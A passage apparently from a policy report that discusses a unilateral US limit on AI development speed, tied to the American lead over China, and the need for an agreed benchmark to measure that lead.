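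Verifying limits abroad requires this research, but IFP thinks the United States may already be able to enforce limits at home, because companies that lied to regulators would face legal action. Congress could therefore begin with a limit that applied only to American companies and ended if China came too close to catching up. If the American lead were eight months and Congress wanted to keep at least three, companies could work at half speed for ten months before the lead shrank to three, which would give them five extra months for safety research. If China agreed to slow down during that time, the limit could continue.

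Such a law would need an agreed measure of the lead over China, because companies that wanted to race again would prefer whichever test showed the smallest lead. In July 2026, the limit would have ended if the lead had been measured by Kimi K3's website-building results, but probably not if it had been measured by the model's hacking results.
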